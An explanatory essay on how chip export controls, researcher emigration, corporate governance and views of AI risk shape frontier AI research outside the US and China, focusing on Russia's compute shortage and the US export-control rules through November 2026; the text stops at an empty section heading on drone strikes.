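# How chip export controls, emigration of researchers, weak corporate governance and views of AI risk affect frontier AI research outside the leading states

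## What frontier AI research requires and which states are behind

Frontier AI research is work to build AI models as capable as the strongest in the world at the time, or to find methods for building them. In late 2026 the United States leads and China is second. Laboratories in other countries also train models, and some are good, but they trail the best.

Foreign restrictions on chip imports, the emigration of researchers and weak corporate governance can each hold back a non-leading state. Corporate governance is weak when a state's rules and institutions do a poor job of settling who controls a company and of protecting its owners from managers, rivals and the state. Russia has suffered from all three problems since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, which makes it the obvious case to study, although their effects are hard to separate. Governments also differ in what they fear from AI, and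 this affects which research they fund and which they restrict.

### How developers build a frontier model

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code, and the training software slightly adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions. The resulting base model can continue a text but follows instructions badly, and later stages make it usable.

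Sber, the state-owned Russian bank that leads the country's AI work, published the order of these stages for a model it released in July 2026. The model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, lists an intermediate stage after pre-training, then fine-tuning on example answers, then training on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers and is rewarded for good ones. Sber credits this stage, which was new in that release, with the model's gains in following instructions.

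Most of the effort in frontier AI research goes into the many smaller experiments that researchers run before a large training run to learn which designs work. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes the same pattern at other laboratories. A country with only enough chips for one large run can therefore follow methods that others have found, but it would need many more to find new ones.

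### The five inputs

Compute is the amount of calculation available for training, testing and running models. It comes from AI chips, processors built for the parallel arithmetic that models need, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Analysts often count compute in "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide (DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million), and much of this compute serves customers rather than research; at OpenAI, the split was roughly even in 2025.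 Still, one million H100-equivalents could simultaneously handle dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that pace holds, a country that stops buying chips will see its share of the world's computing power halve roughly every nine months, even if all its chips keep working.

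Skilled people are the second input, and AI research needs several kinds of specialist. *GigaChat Family* (Mamedov et al., 2025), a paper on Sber's earlier models, lists separate groups for pre-training data, training, fine-tuning, evaluation and tokenization, which means cutting text into units that a model can process. Much of the skill lies in keeping a huge training run from going wrong. For GigaChat 3.5, Sber's engineers paired every feature that sped up the model with another that kept its training stable.

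Capital pays for both. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch. Shortly before Sber unveiled its newest flagship in November 2026, experts estimated that the bank's largest model cost 4–6 billion roubles to develop, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026). That is roughly $50–75 million at the exchange rate of late 2025. The ratio between the two companies' figures is near a thousand, but it is only a rough guide to the gap because it compares a yearly compute budget with the cost of one model.

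Training data includes text, code, images and, increasingly, records of tasks done well or badly. States outside the lead may have an advantage in data in their own languages. Sber's GigaChat 3.5 scored 67.3 on MERA, a Russian-language test, while V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 61.7 despite being stronger on several general tests. Better Russian data is the likely reason, though Sber's table of results is not enough to prove it.

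The fifth input is institutions that let companies combine the other four. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others under contracts worth billions. Companies build a data centre for a tenant only if they have some confidence that the tenant will still exist and control its own money in five years.

People disagree, even inside Sber, about how far one input can replace another. Alexander Vedyakhin, the bank's first deputy chief executive, told Reuters in November 2025: "What we can't achieve with sheer numbers, we achieve with skill." *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss* (Fabrichnaya and Bryanski, 2025) also reports that he admitted Russia would struggle to match the leaders in computing and that the gap would probably grow. Mamedov and colleagues had said that so few foundation models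 existed for Russian mainly because of the computing resources required.

### Capacity, access and use

People often call a country "ahead" or "behind" in AI without specifying whether they mean research capacity, access or use. Research capacity is what a country's laboratories could produce with the chips, people, money and institutions they have. Access is the ability to run models made elsewhere, either over the internet or by downloading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, run and adapt. Use is what companies, citizens, spies and soldiers do with AI.

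Russia lacks the capacity for frontier research, but it has some access to frontier models and makes some use of them. KCSI, a centre for the study of intelligence at King's College London, describes how Russian intelligence services use American and Chinese models, which Russia cannot match, for propaganda and cyber operations. They can do so because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Ordinary Russians also have access, though it is awkward to get. Georgi Kantchev of the *Wall Street Journal* reported, in an article that To Vima carried in December 2025, that their bank cards no longer work abroad, so they pay for ChatGPT through middlemen or with cards issued in Kazakhstan or Armenia. Use is patchy, and Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, said in 2025 that most Russian industries were "millions of light years away from AI".

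A government that can download the models it needs may still have reasons to want the capacity to build its own. Vedyakhin told Reuters that confidential data must not go into a foreign model, and that Russia needs two or three original models of its own for public services, health care and education. This is the usual argument for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can build or run without foreign suppliers, but it does not fully justify *frontier* research. An open-weight model on a Russian server sends no data abroad, and a hospital can use a model somewhat less capable than the best. The stronger worry is that foreign developers could stop releasing their models, and a state without the capacity to build its own could do little about it.

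### Who leads, and by how much

National shares of compute are the closest thing to a direct measure of capacity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, in an estimate dated October 2026, puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%, roughly. The American lead is growing. The US took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data. Counting chips instead of computing power would overstate China's capacity, because China has about 18% of the chips but many of them are weaker types.

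Epoch's researchers work mainly from customs records, which they can do because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. Smuggled chips are harder to track. An older Epoch AI dataset of known computing clusters put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15% in May 2025. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese figures in such data as a lower bound because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. There is little doubt that the US is ahead of China, but China's exact share is uncertain.

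Measuring AI compute by location can also mislead about who controls it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of their data centres are abroad, and the engineers who use them may work in the United States. Counts of data centres are even more misleading, because they ignore size, which is what matters for training. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows a relatively high number of data centres in Russia. But of the 60 or so largest AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026, most were American and three were Chinese, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

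Another approach is to add up the compute used to train notable models. Poleg did this with Epoch's database in August 2026 and found that the US and China accounted for nearly all of it. The sum includes only models in the database with a training compute estimate, so it may leave out modest work elsewhere, though it is unlikely to leave out a frontier model.

The race is much closer in rankings of the models themselves. On Arena, a website where users compare two answers and vote for the better one, the top American model of early 2026 had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one 1,464, according to Stanford HAI. With a difference of *d* points, the higher-rated model should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes, ties aside. For 39 points this is about 56%, a difference that a user chatting with both would barely notice. But votes on short conversations reflect pleasantness and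 fluency as well as ability, and they are weak evidence of whether a model can work alone for hours on a hard problem.

Composite indices combine all this with many other measures. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) compares countries on research, investment, infrastructure and more. Its 42 indicators cover eight areas, including government policy and public opinion (Outlook Business, *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*). The US scored 78.6, China 36.95 and India, in third place, 21.59 (Priyadarshini, 2025, *India Emerges as World's Third Most Competitive AI Power*). India's rank reflects the size and liveliness of its AI sector; on Poleg's figures, its share of frontier training must be close to nil. Scores also depend heavily on how an index weights its indicators. A Chinese state institute's index of 46 countries, published in July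 2026, gave the US 78.44 and China 60.49 (刘, 2026, *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*). China's score is less than half the American score in the first index and more than three-quarters of it in the second, though both indices put all other countries far behind.

### Russia's place

Russia ranked 28th of 36 countries in Stanford's tool in November 2025, To Vima reported. That ranking uses data up to 2024, and no newer edition has appeared, though Stanford HAI promised in its *AI Index Report 2026* to release one by the end of 2026. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) is more recent and ranks Russia 22nd of 24, but it does not measure frontier research. It is a trade publication's opinion piece that gives equal weight to six dimensions, including utilities and connectivity, and it puts France, the United States and Norway within half a point of each other.

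Model quality is a better indicator. In December 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of Arena, below old versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, although Russian developers should be strongest in that language. Weeks earlier, Vedyakhin had told Reuters that Sber's newest model was on a par with ChatGPT 5.0, that Russia was one of seven countries with home-grown AI, and that the US and China were six to nine months ahead.

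Sber has released two flagships since the start of July 2026, and its published scores have become more specific. GigaChat 3.5 averaged 60.1 across fifteen tests, just below the 61.0 of DeepSeek V3.2, which came out in December 2025. The two were level in Russian conversation. On Terminal-Bench 2, where a model must complete tasks by itself on a computer, GigaChat scored 13.5 and DeepSeek 29.2. A conversation ranking would not show this gap, which is in the kind of work where frontier models have improved most. DeepSeek had released a newer generation by then, but Sber compared only its base model, not its finished one, with a model from that generation.

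GigaChat 4 followed in November 2026, with open weights. Sber told CNews that a Russian model can now work through long tasks with software tools, as leading foreign models can (*Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4*, 2026). In Sber's tests, GigaChat 4 scored 86 points in Russian dialogue, against 82 for the next best, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and tied for first place in general tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 87. These scores come from a company release on ITWeb, *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026). The release compares the model with five Chinese and French rivals but no American ones, and for agent work it gives only a 15-point gain over GigaChat 3.5, without the rivals' scores. Taken at face value, the results put Sber level with good open-weight models, but they don't show that it has reached the frontier.

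Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive now in London, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Russia was "years behind", while Vedyakhin spoke of months. They may be measuring different things. A country that is behind can keep its models fairly close to the leaders' by borrowing. GigaChat 3.5 uses an attention method that DeepSeek published in 2024, and some other leading Russian models are adaptations of Chinese ones. Podorozhnyy's estimate looks closer to the truth as a measure of Russia's own capacity, meaning how long it would need to reach the same point with no one to borrow from.

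The causal claim to test is that fewer chips, fewer researchers and weaker companies each reduce a country's frontier research. If so, a country that improved on one of the three, with the other two unchanged, would do more such research than before. Russia's decline fits this claim, but it would fit equally well if the shortage of chips had caused nearly all of it. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence from countries that are weak in only one of the three.

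## How export controls on AI chips work

The shortage of chips is the only one of the three problems that foreign governments cause on purpose. They do it with export controls, rules that forbid sending listed goods or technology to certain countries or users without a government licence. The most important controls for AI come from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS usually requires the seller to apply for a licence, rather than banning the sale outright, and announces in advance how it will treat applications. A "presumption of denial" means that BIS will reject almost all of them, while "case-by-case review" means that it may approve some.

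A single order can involve most of these rules. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia wants to buy servers containing 1,000 Nvidia H200 chips, which date from 2024, and rent them to AI developers. The seller has to work out whether the chips are on the control list, where they are going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will do with them.

### Which chips need a licence

BIS scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer cannot lower the score by quoting a different precision.

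The main control covers chips that score 4,800 or more. A second test divides the score by the chip's area, to catch small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. The H200 scores more than three times the main threshold. Under the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, a seller applying for a licence adds up the scores of all the chips in the order, which comes to 15.8 million for the Malaysian order.

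With a fixed threshold, chip designers know exactly what they may still sell. The first version of the control, from October 2022, also considered how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection test. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,370, just under a lower threshold of 2,400 for less capable chips. The H20 calculates slowly but has fast memory, which makes it much better at running finished models than at training new ones.

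### Who needs a licence

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into lettered groups. Sellers need a licence to send AI chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS created D:1 over national security concerns and D:4 over missile technology, while D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Malaysia is in none of these groups, so until November 2026 sellers did not need a licence merely because the chips were going there.

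Since November 2023, sales of controlled chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau have required a licence, wherever the company operates. BIS (2026) restated this in guidance of 31 May. The withdrawal of a later rule had left the point unclear, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A seller must therefore treat a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company much like its parent in Beijing.

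BIS also keeps a blacklist of companies and institutions, the Entity List. It added 140 names in December 2024 alone (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). The restrictions generally apply only to the companies listed, so a listed company can trade through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS wrote a rule extending them to any foreign firm at least half owned by listed companies, but then suspended it until November 2026 (JD Supra, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*). It has since extended the suspension (PolicyRisk, *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*). For AI chips, the headquarters test closes much of this gap, but not for listed companies from countries outside D:5.

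### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

US export controls apply to the H200s in the Malaysian order even if the chips never enter the United States, because the foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200s in Taiwan, and another company could build the servers there and ship them straight to Malaysia.

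The rule has a product test and a destination test. A foreign-made chip meets the product test if it performs well enough to be on the control list and is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or of a factory whose essential machines are themselves direct products of such technology or software. Advanced chip factories all use American machines, so in practice every advanced AI chip meets this test. The destination test concerns where the chip is going and who takes part in the deal. Under the January 2025 wording, which the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule* reproduces, a chip meets this test if any party to the deal has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, even if that party is only a purchaser or an intermediate recipient.

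BIS has kept the worldwide reach of its rule on advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 chip shipped from Taiwan to France is therefore subject to US rules, although the French buyer normally needs no licence.

TSMC also makes chips that other companies design, including Chinese ones. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries to the Entity List with a "footnote 4" designation. Any foundry in the world now needs a US licence to send them the chips they have designed, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. But a designer can order chips through another company, and a foundry may not know what a chip is for. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated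 Circuits* (2025) therefore set out checks for foundries and chip packagers. These companies must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise or the designer is on an approved list.

The controls depend on a handful of companies. TSMC makes nearly all of the best AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the lithography machines for printing the finest patterns on silicon. Tokyo Electron in Japan and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States make most of the other critical tools. A buyer these companies turn away has no comparable supplier. The companies have good reason to comply because they rely on American parts, software or customers, and the US Bureau of Industry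 and Security can blacklist foreign firms too.

US export controls would be harder to enforce without the licensing rules that two allies, Japan and the Netherlands, have applied to advanced chipmaking machines since 2023. Suppliers also know little about what happens after the first sale, and a reseller in a third country can pass servers on to a prohibited buyer. This diversion is the main weakness of controls on finished chips.

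### Finished chips and the machines that make them

A ban on finished chips immediately restricts new supply, but chips already in the country keep working. Smuggling is also fairly easy, because a server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars fits in a crate.

Controls on chipmaking machines work more slowly. A chip factory can keep using the equipment it has, so the controls may not hurt it until years later, when it would otherwise have moved to a finer process. But a lithography machine is very hard to divert, because it is the size of a bus and needs the manufacturer's engineers to keep it running. If the machine controls hold, a country under a chip ban cannot escape the ban by making its own chips. The controls also give that country a strong reason to develop its own machines, which could undo the controls over a decade or more.

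Which control hurts more depends on the country. Controls on chipmaking machines could do a lot of harm to China, which has large chipmakers. They have little effect today on a state with no advanced chip factories, though they will make it harder for that state to build one.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its 2022 and 2023 rules aimed to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. In December 2024 BIS created eight new control categories and extended its controls over equipment made outside the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The same package covered high-bandwidth memory, which a Chinese designer needs to build a competitive AI chip even if a Chinese factory can make the processor. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues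 Concurrent Rules* describes the purpose as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

### From 2022 to the H200 licences

The controls on Russia came first and were much less targeted. On 24 February 2022, the day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US government began to require licences to export nearly all controlled electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment to Russia, and adopted a policy of denying them. It also wrote new foreign direct product rules for Russia, and the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan introduced similar restrictions. The aim was to deprive a military at war of technology, so the controls covered chips whether or not they were useful for AI.

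The US began to restrict AI chips specifically in August 2022, when officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its two best chips to China or Russia. That October, the US issued a rule on chips and chipmaking machines for China. SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, shows five rounds of changes between then and January 2025.

The last of them, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have extended a policy on adversaries to the whole world. Eighteen close allies, including France and South Korea, could have bought chips freely, while embargoed countries would have remained barred. Most other states, including India and the United Arab Emirates, would each have had a national allocation of about 790 million TPP through 2027, or some 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally have approved licences up to a country's allocation and refused them beyond it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's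 *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models, according to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

US policy on chip sales to China tightened and then loosened in 2025. In April the government began requiring a licence even for Nvidia's H20. In August it agreed to grant licences if Nvidia handed over 15% of the revenue, and in December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, with the government taking a 25% share.

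In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips exported from the United States to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must score under 21,000 TPP and have memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits, but its next generation, Blackwell, is well above them. The seller must have the chips tested in a laboratory, and sales to China may not exceed half of the volume sold in the United States. The easier terms do not extend to re-exports from other countries. As Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* points out, they seem to be reserved for chips on which a 25% US import tariff has been paid, so a chip made in Taiwan would have to be shipped to the United States before going to China.

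Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the third quarter of its 2026 financial reporting, then stopped. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told analysts on 17 November that the company's forecast no longer included such sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". The government had not withdrawn its approval. A supplier can decline to make a sale that its licence permits, which leaves the buyer no better off than under a ban.

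### The November 2026 rule

Until late 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy H200 chips could rent them. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across South-East Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). The House of Representatives passed a bill against such arrangements in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026).

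BIS issued a regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it announced on 16 November and put into force three days later. Sellers now need a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS will consider applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts on commercial websites are exempt.

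According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold for a significant volume is 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H200s, and OpenAI was using more than two thousand times as much at the end of 2025. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres linked to work as one. Under that wording, a Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. It could use them for small experiments, which take up most of a laboratory's research compute, but not for one large training run.

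BIS also named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Exporters now need a licence to send AI chips there unless the recipient is American or has an American ultimate parent, in which case they have to file reports instead.

The Malaysian order now needs a licence because of its destination, although the same order from Microsoft or Amazon for a data centre on the next plot would not. But the control on renting covers American operators too, so either buyer would need a licence to set aside 800 of the 1,000 chips for Chinese tenants. This applies even if the buyer finds those tenants a year after delivery, because the control covers later changes in use. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut them off, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The same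 limit applies to Russian and Iranian companies, although the debate in Washington was almost entirely about China.

In the same document, BIS made it harder for Chinese chip designers to persuade a foundry that their product is not an AI chip. It also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

BIS says it issued the rule because rented computing could be used to train and run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule calls such models "super intelligence", a term that a recent executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence". The press release adds a commercial aim, the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate purposes (BIS, 2026). These aims conflict, and so do the agencies behind them. According to the release, the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State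 Department official, took this as proof that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end", according to TechSpot.

It is also odd to license H200s for sale inside China while restricting the rental of the same chips in Malaysia. One defence is that the direct sales have a volume cap and a known buyer, which the rentals lacked. Still, a government worried only about Chinese military AI would probably have allowed neither.

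### States that need permission

The controls are not aimed at the five countries, and their companies can still get chips, but they can no longer be certain of getting them. A Brazilian or Indonesian company that wants to build a large cluster must now persuade officials in Washington before it can count on delivery, while an American competitor in the same city can order at once. This pushes new capacity towards American owners. Local researchers may still be able to rent it, but their government has less of the control that sovereign AI is meant to provide.

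Advance approval and bargaining can make permission more predictable. In 2024 BIS opened a scheme to approve trustworthy data centres in advance, so that exporters need not apply for each shipment (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export License Exception Expanded*). Governments can also bargain, as the Gulf states have done. In July 2026 BIS announced that it was easing controls for the United Arab Emirates. Both routes favour states that have something to offer the United States or are willing to accept its inspections.

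A state that needs US permission to import AI chips also has to police its own companies. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore first responded that it was studying the details, and says the rule could end the region's data-centre boom. AIAIAI.FYI reports that by early December the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled by customers or suppliers since the rule came out.

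France, South Korea and India are outside the licensing groups and can, for now, buy chips without a licence. On 20 November Trump said that the United States was not allowing data centres to go to other countries, because China would take them all. He promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that built them, but gave no details and admitted that he had not yet briefed his officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The published rule contains no such ban, but companies deciding whether to spend billions on a data centre abroad have to allow for the possibility that the next rule will include one.

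## What Russia lost when its chip imports were cut

Since February 2022, Russian companies have had almost no chance of getting a US licence for AI chips, while companies in Brazil and Singapore may still get one. Renting chips soon became difficult too, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google paused cloud sales to new Russian customers within a month of the invasion of Ukraine, according to Fortune (2022). A laboratory in this position has to train smaller models or train them more slowly, try fewer ideas, and pay more for any chips it finds.

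### The cost of one large run

Consider a training run of 10^26 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but it spends much of a real run waiting for data, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips needed is therefore

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000.

According to Mironenko's *How Russia is losing the AI race*, advanced GPUs can cost $30,000 to $40,000 each, and more in Russia because of the extra logistics. At those prices, the chips alone would cost $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion, though the laboratory could reuse them for its next run. Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture funding in 2024, enough to buy 750 to 1,000 chips, which would take eight to eleven years to finish the run.

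Sber has far more money than the start-ups. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) puts the combined AI hardware budget of all Russian companies at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion. At the prices above, the whole budget would buy 37,000 to 83,000 H100s, which is enough for the run but less than 5% of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

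A developer can also do good work with smaller training runs. Anthropic reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that it trained most of the models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A run a tenth of that size needs about 2,900 chips for 100 days. Those chips cost roughly $100 million, which Sber could afford.

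But Anthropic could use so little computation partly because its researchers had found efficient methods through experiments, which also take computation. If a laboratory uses three operations on experiments for every one in the final run, the smaller run and its experiments together require the equivalent of 11,600 chips for 100 days. A laboratory with only 2,900 chips would need more than a year.

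Gref, Sber's chief executive, gives much the same explanation. He told a technology conference in 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the gap would persist, according to Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026). He said the winners now are those who can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a lot of computing power. Gref has an interest in blaming hardware rather than his engineers, but the numbers support his explanation.

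### What the trade figures show

Using UN trade data, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by To Vima estimated that Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential for AI development were 84% below their pre-war level in 2024. The share of these imports from China and Hong Kong had risen from about 22% in 2021 to 92%.

The share from China and Hong Kong probably rose because imports from everywhere else nearly stopped, not because Chinese supply surged. If Russia imported 100 units' worth of chips in 2021, 22 came from China and Hong Kong. After the 84% fall, only 16 remained, of which 92%, or a little under 15, came from China and Hong Kong. Shipments from there therefore fell by about a third, while shipments from everywhere else fell from 78 to just over 1. Many of the remaining chips may still be American, because a trader in Hong Kong can resell Nvidia products.

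Trade records of Russia's chip imports have serious gaps. Russia stopped publishing detailed customs statistics in 2022, so outsiders rely on what its trading partners declare. Nvidia chips reach Russia through China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and India, according to Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*, and a chip declared as an import to Turkey may never be recorded as a Russian import. Customs categories are also too broad to separate the best AI chips from ordinary processors. These gaps could make the fall in imports look larger than it was. Higher prices could make it look smaller, because trade statistics usually record value, and the same money now buys fewer chips.

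MSU-270, a supercomputer that Moscow State University launched in 2024, runs on Nvidia chips bought through a Chinese company, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” AI on Chinese Chips*. The tender documents concealed this by listing every component under an invented brand, "Solar Peak", but the specifications of the cables, modules and other parts matched Nvidia's products. Reuters has reported that Russia built the supercomputers it uses to train AI before the war, but MSU-270 appears to be an exception.

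Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm TAdviser valued the Russian market for AI accelerators at 62.7 billion roubles (roughly $750 million) in 2025, up about 20% in a year. Nvidia cards made up around 84% of the units sold, but the most popular model was the RTX 4060, a mid-range gaming card with a tenth of the H100's memory. It can run a small model, but thousands of them would make a very poor training cluster.

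The supply of proper AI servers seems to have shrunk further since the *Journal*'s 2024 figures. Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian newspaper, found that unofficial imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to bne IntelliNews. At the usual eight chips per server, that is a fall from well over ten thousand chips to a few hundred. If this is right, Russia could still have collected enough chips for a sizeable training run in 2024, but not in 2026.

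### Why a cluster is harder to buy than a chip

"The crucial problem is buying them at scale," Podorozhnyy, the former Russian technology executive, told the *Journal*. A large training run divides work among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. The chips need fast switches and cables, and should preferably be the same type, since the slowest can hold up the rest. A middleman who fills an order from many small consignments may deliver mixed models, months apart, without the networking equipment to connect them. A large order is also more likely to attract the attention of the manufacturer or customs officers.

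The sanctions cover servers and switching equipment as well as chips, as The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* points out, and the systems companies build through middlemen are more expensive, less reliable and older. The unofficial market supplies H100s, but Buksha (2025) estimates in *Russia at the Forefront of Front-Line AI* that its stock keeps Russia two to three years behind.

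Nvidia is making such purchases harder, according to a sponsored interview in Vedomosti with Artem Karanovich of Reksoft, a Russian IT company that sells help with switching to other chips. bne IntelliNews reports that Nvidia can tell from network delays which country a chip is in, and can block chips in Russia. The check would presumably not work on a cluster kept off the internet.

The chip shortage also affects who gets to do research inside Russia. According to T-invariant's sources, only a narrow circle around Moscow State University's AI institute, which Putin's daughter Katerina Tikhonova heads, can use the university's MSU-270 supercomputer. Other scientists at the university have to use an older machine that often breaks down.

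Russian companies could get around the loss of chip imports by using foreign data centres. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026) reports that a new decree allows this with the permission of the security services. Kazakhstan is the obvious candidate, since many Russian companies already work there and one of its banks, Freedom Holding, is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. But the bank's head, Timur Turlov, has given up his Russian citizenship and cut business ties with Russia. The seller would also need a licence under the US rule of November 2026 if it knew that Russian companies would rent a large share of the machines. It seems possible to run a few small experiments in Kazakhstan, but not a frontier training run.

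Russian companies would struggle to power their chips even if they could import as many as they wanted. Sites with enough electricity are scarce for reasons other than export controls. The 29,000 H100s in the example would draw about 40 megawatts, including cooling. Finding land for a 60-megawatt data centre in Moscow or St Petersburg can take up to three years, according to The Russia Program. bne IntelliNews reports that utilities around Moscow are refusing to connect any new data centres.

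### The drone strikes of October 2026

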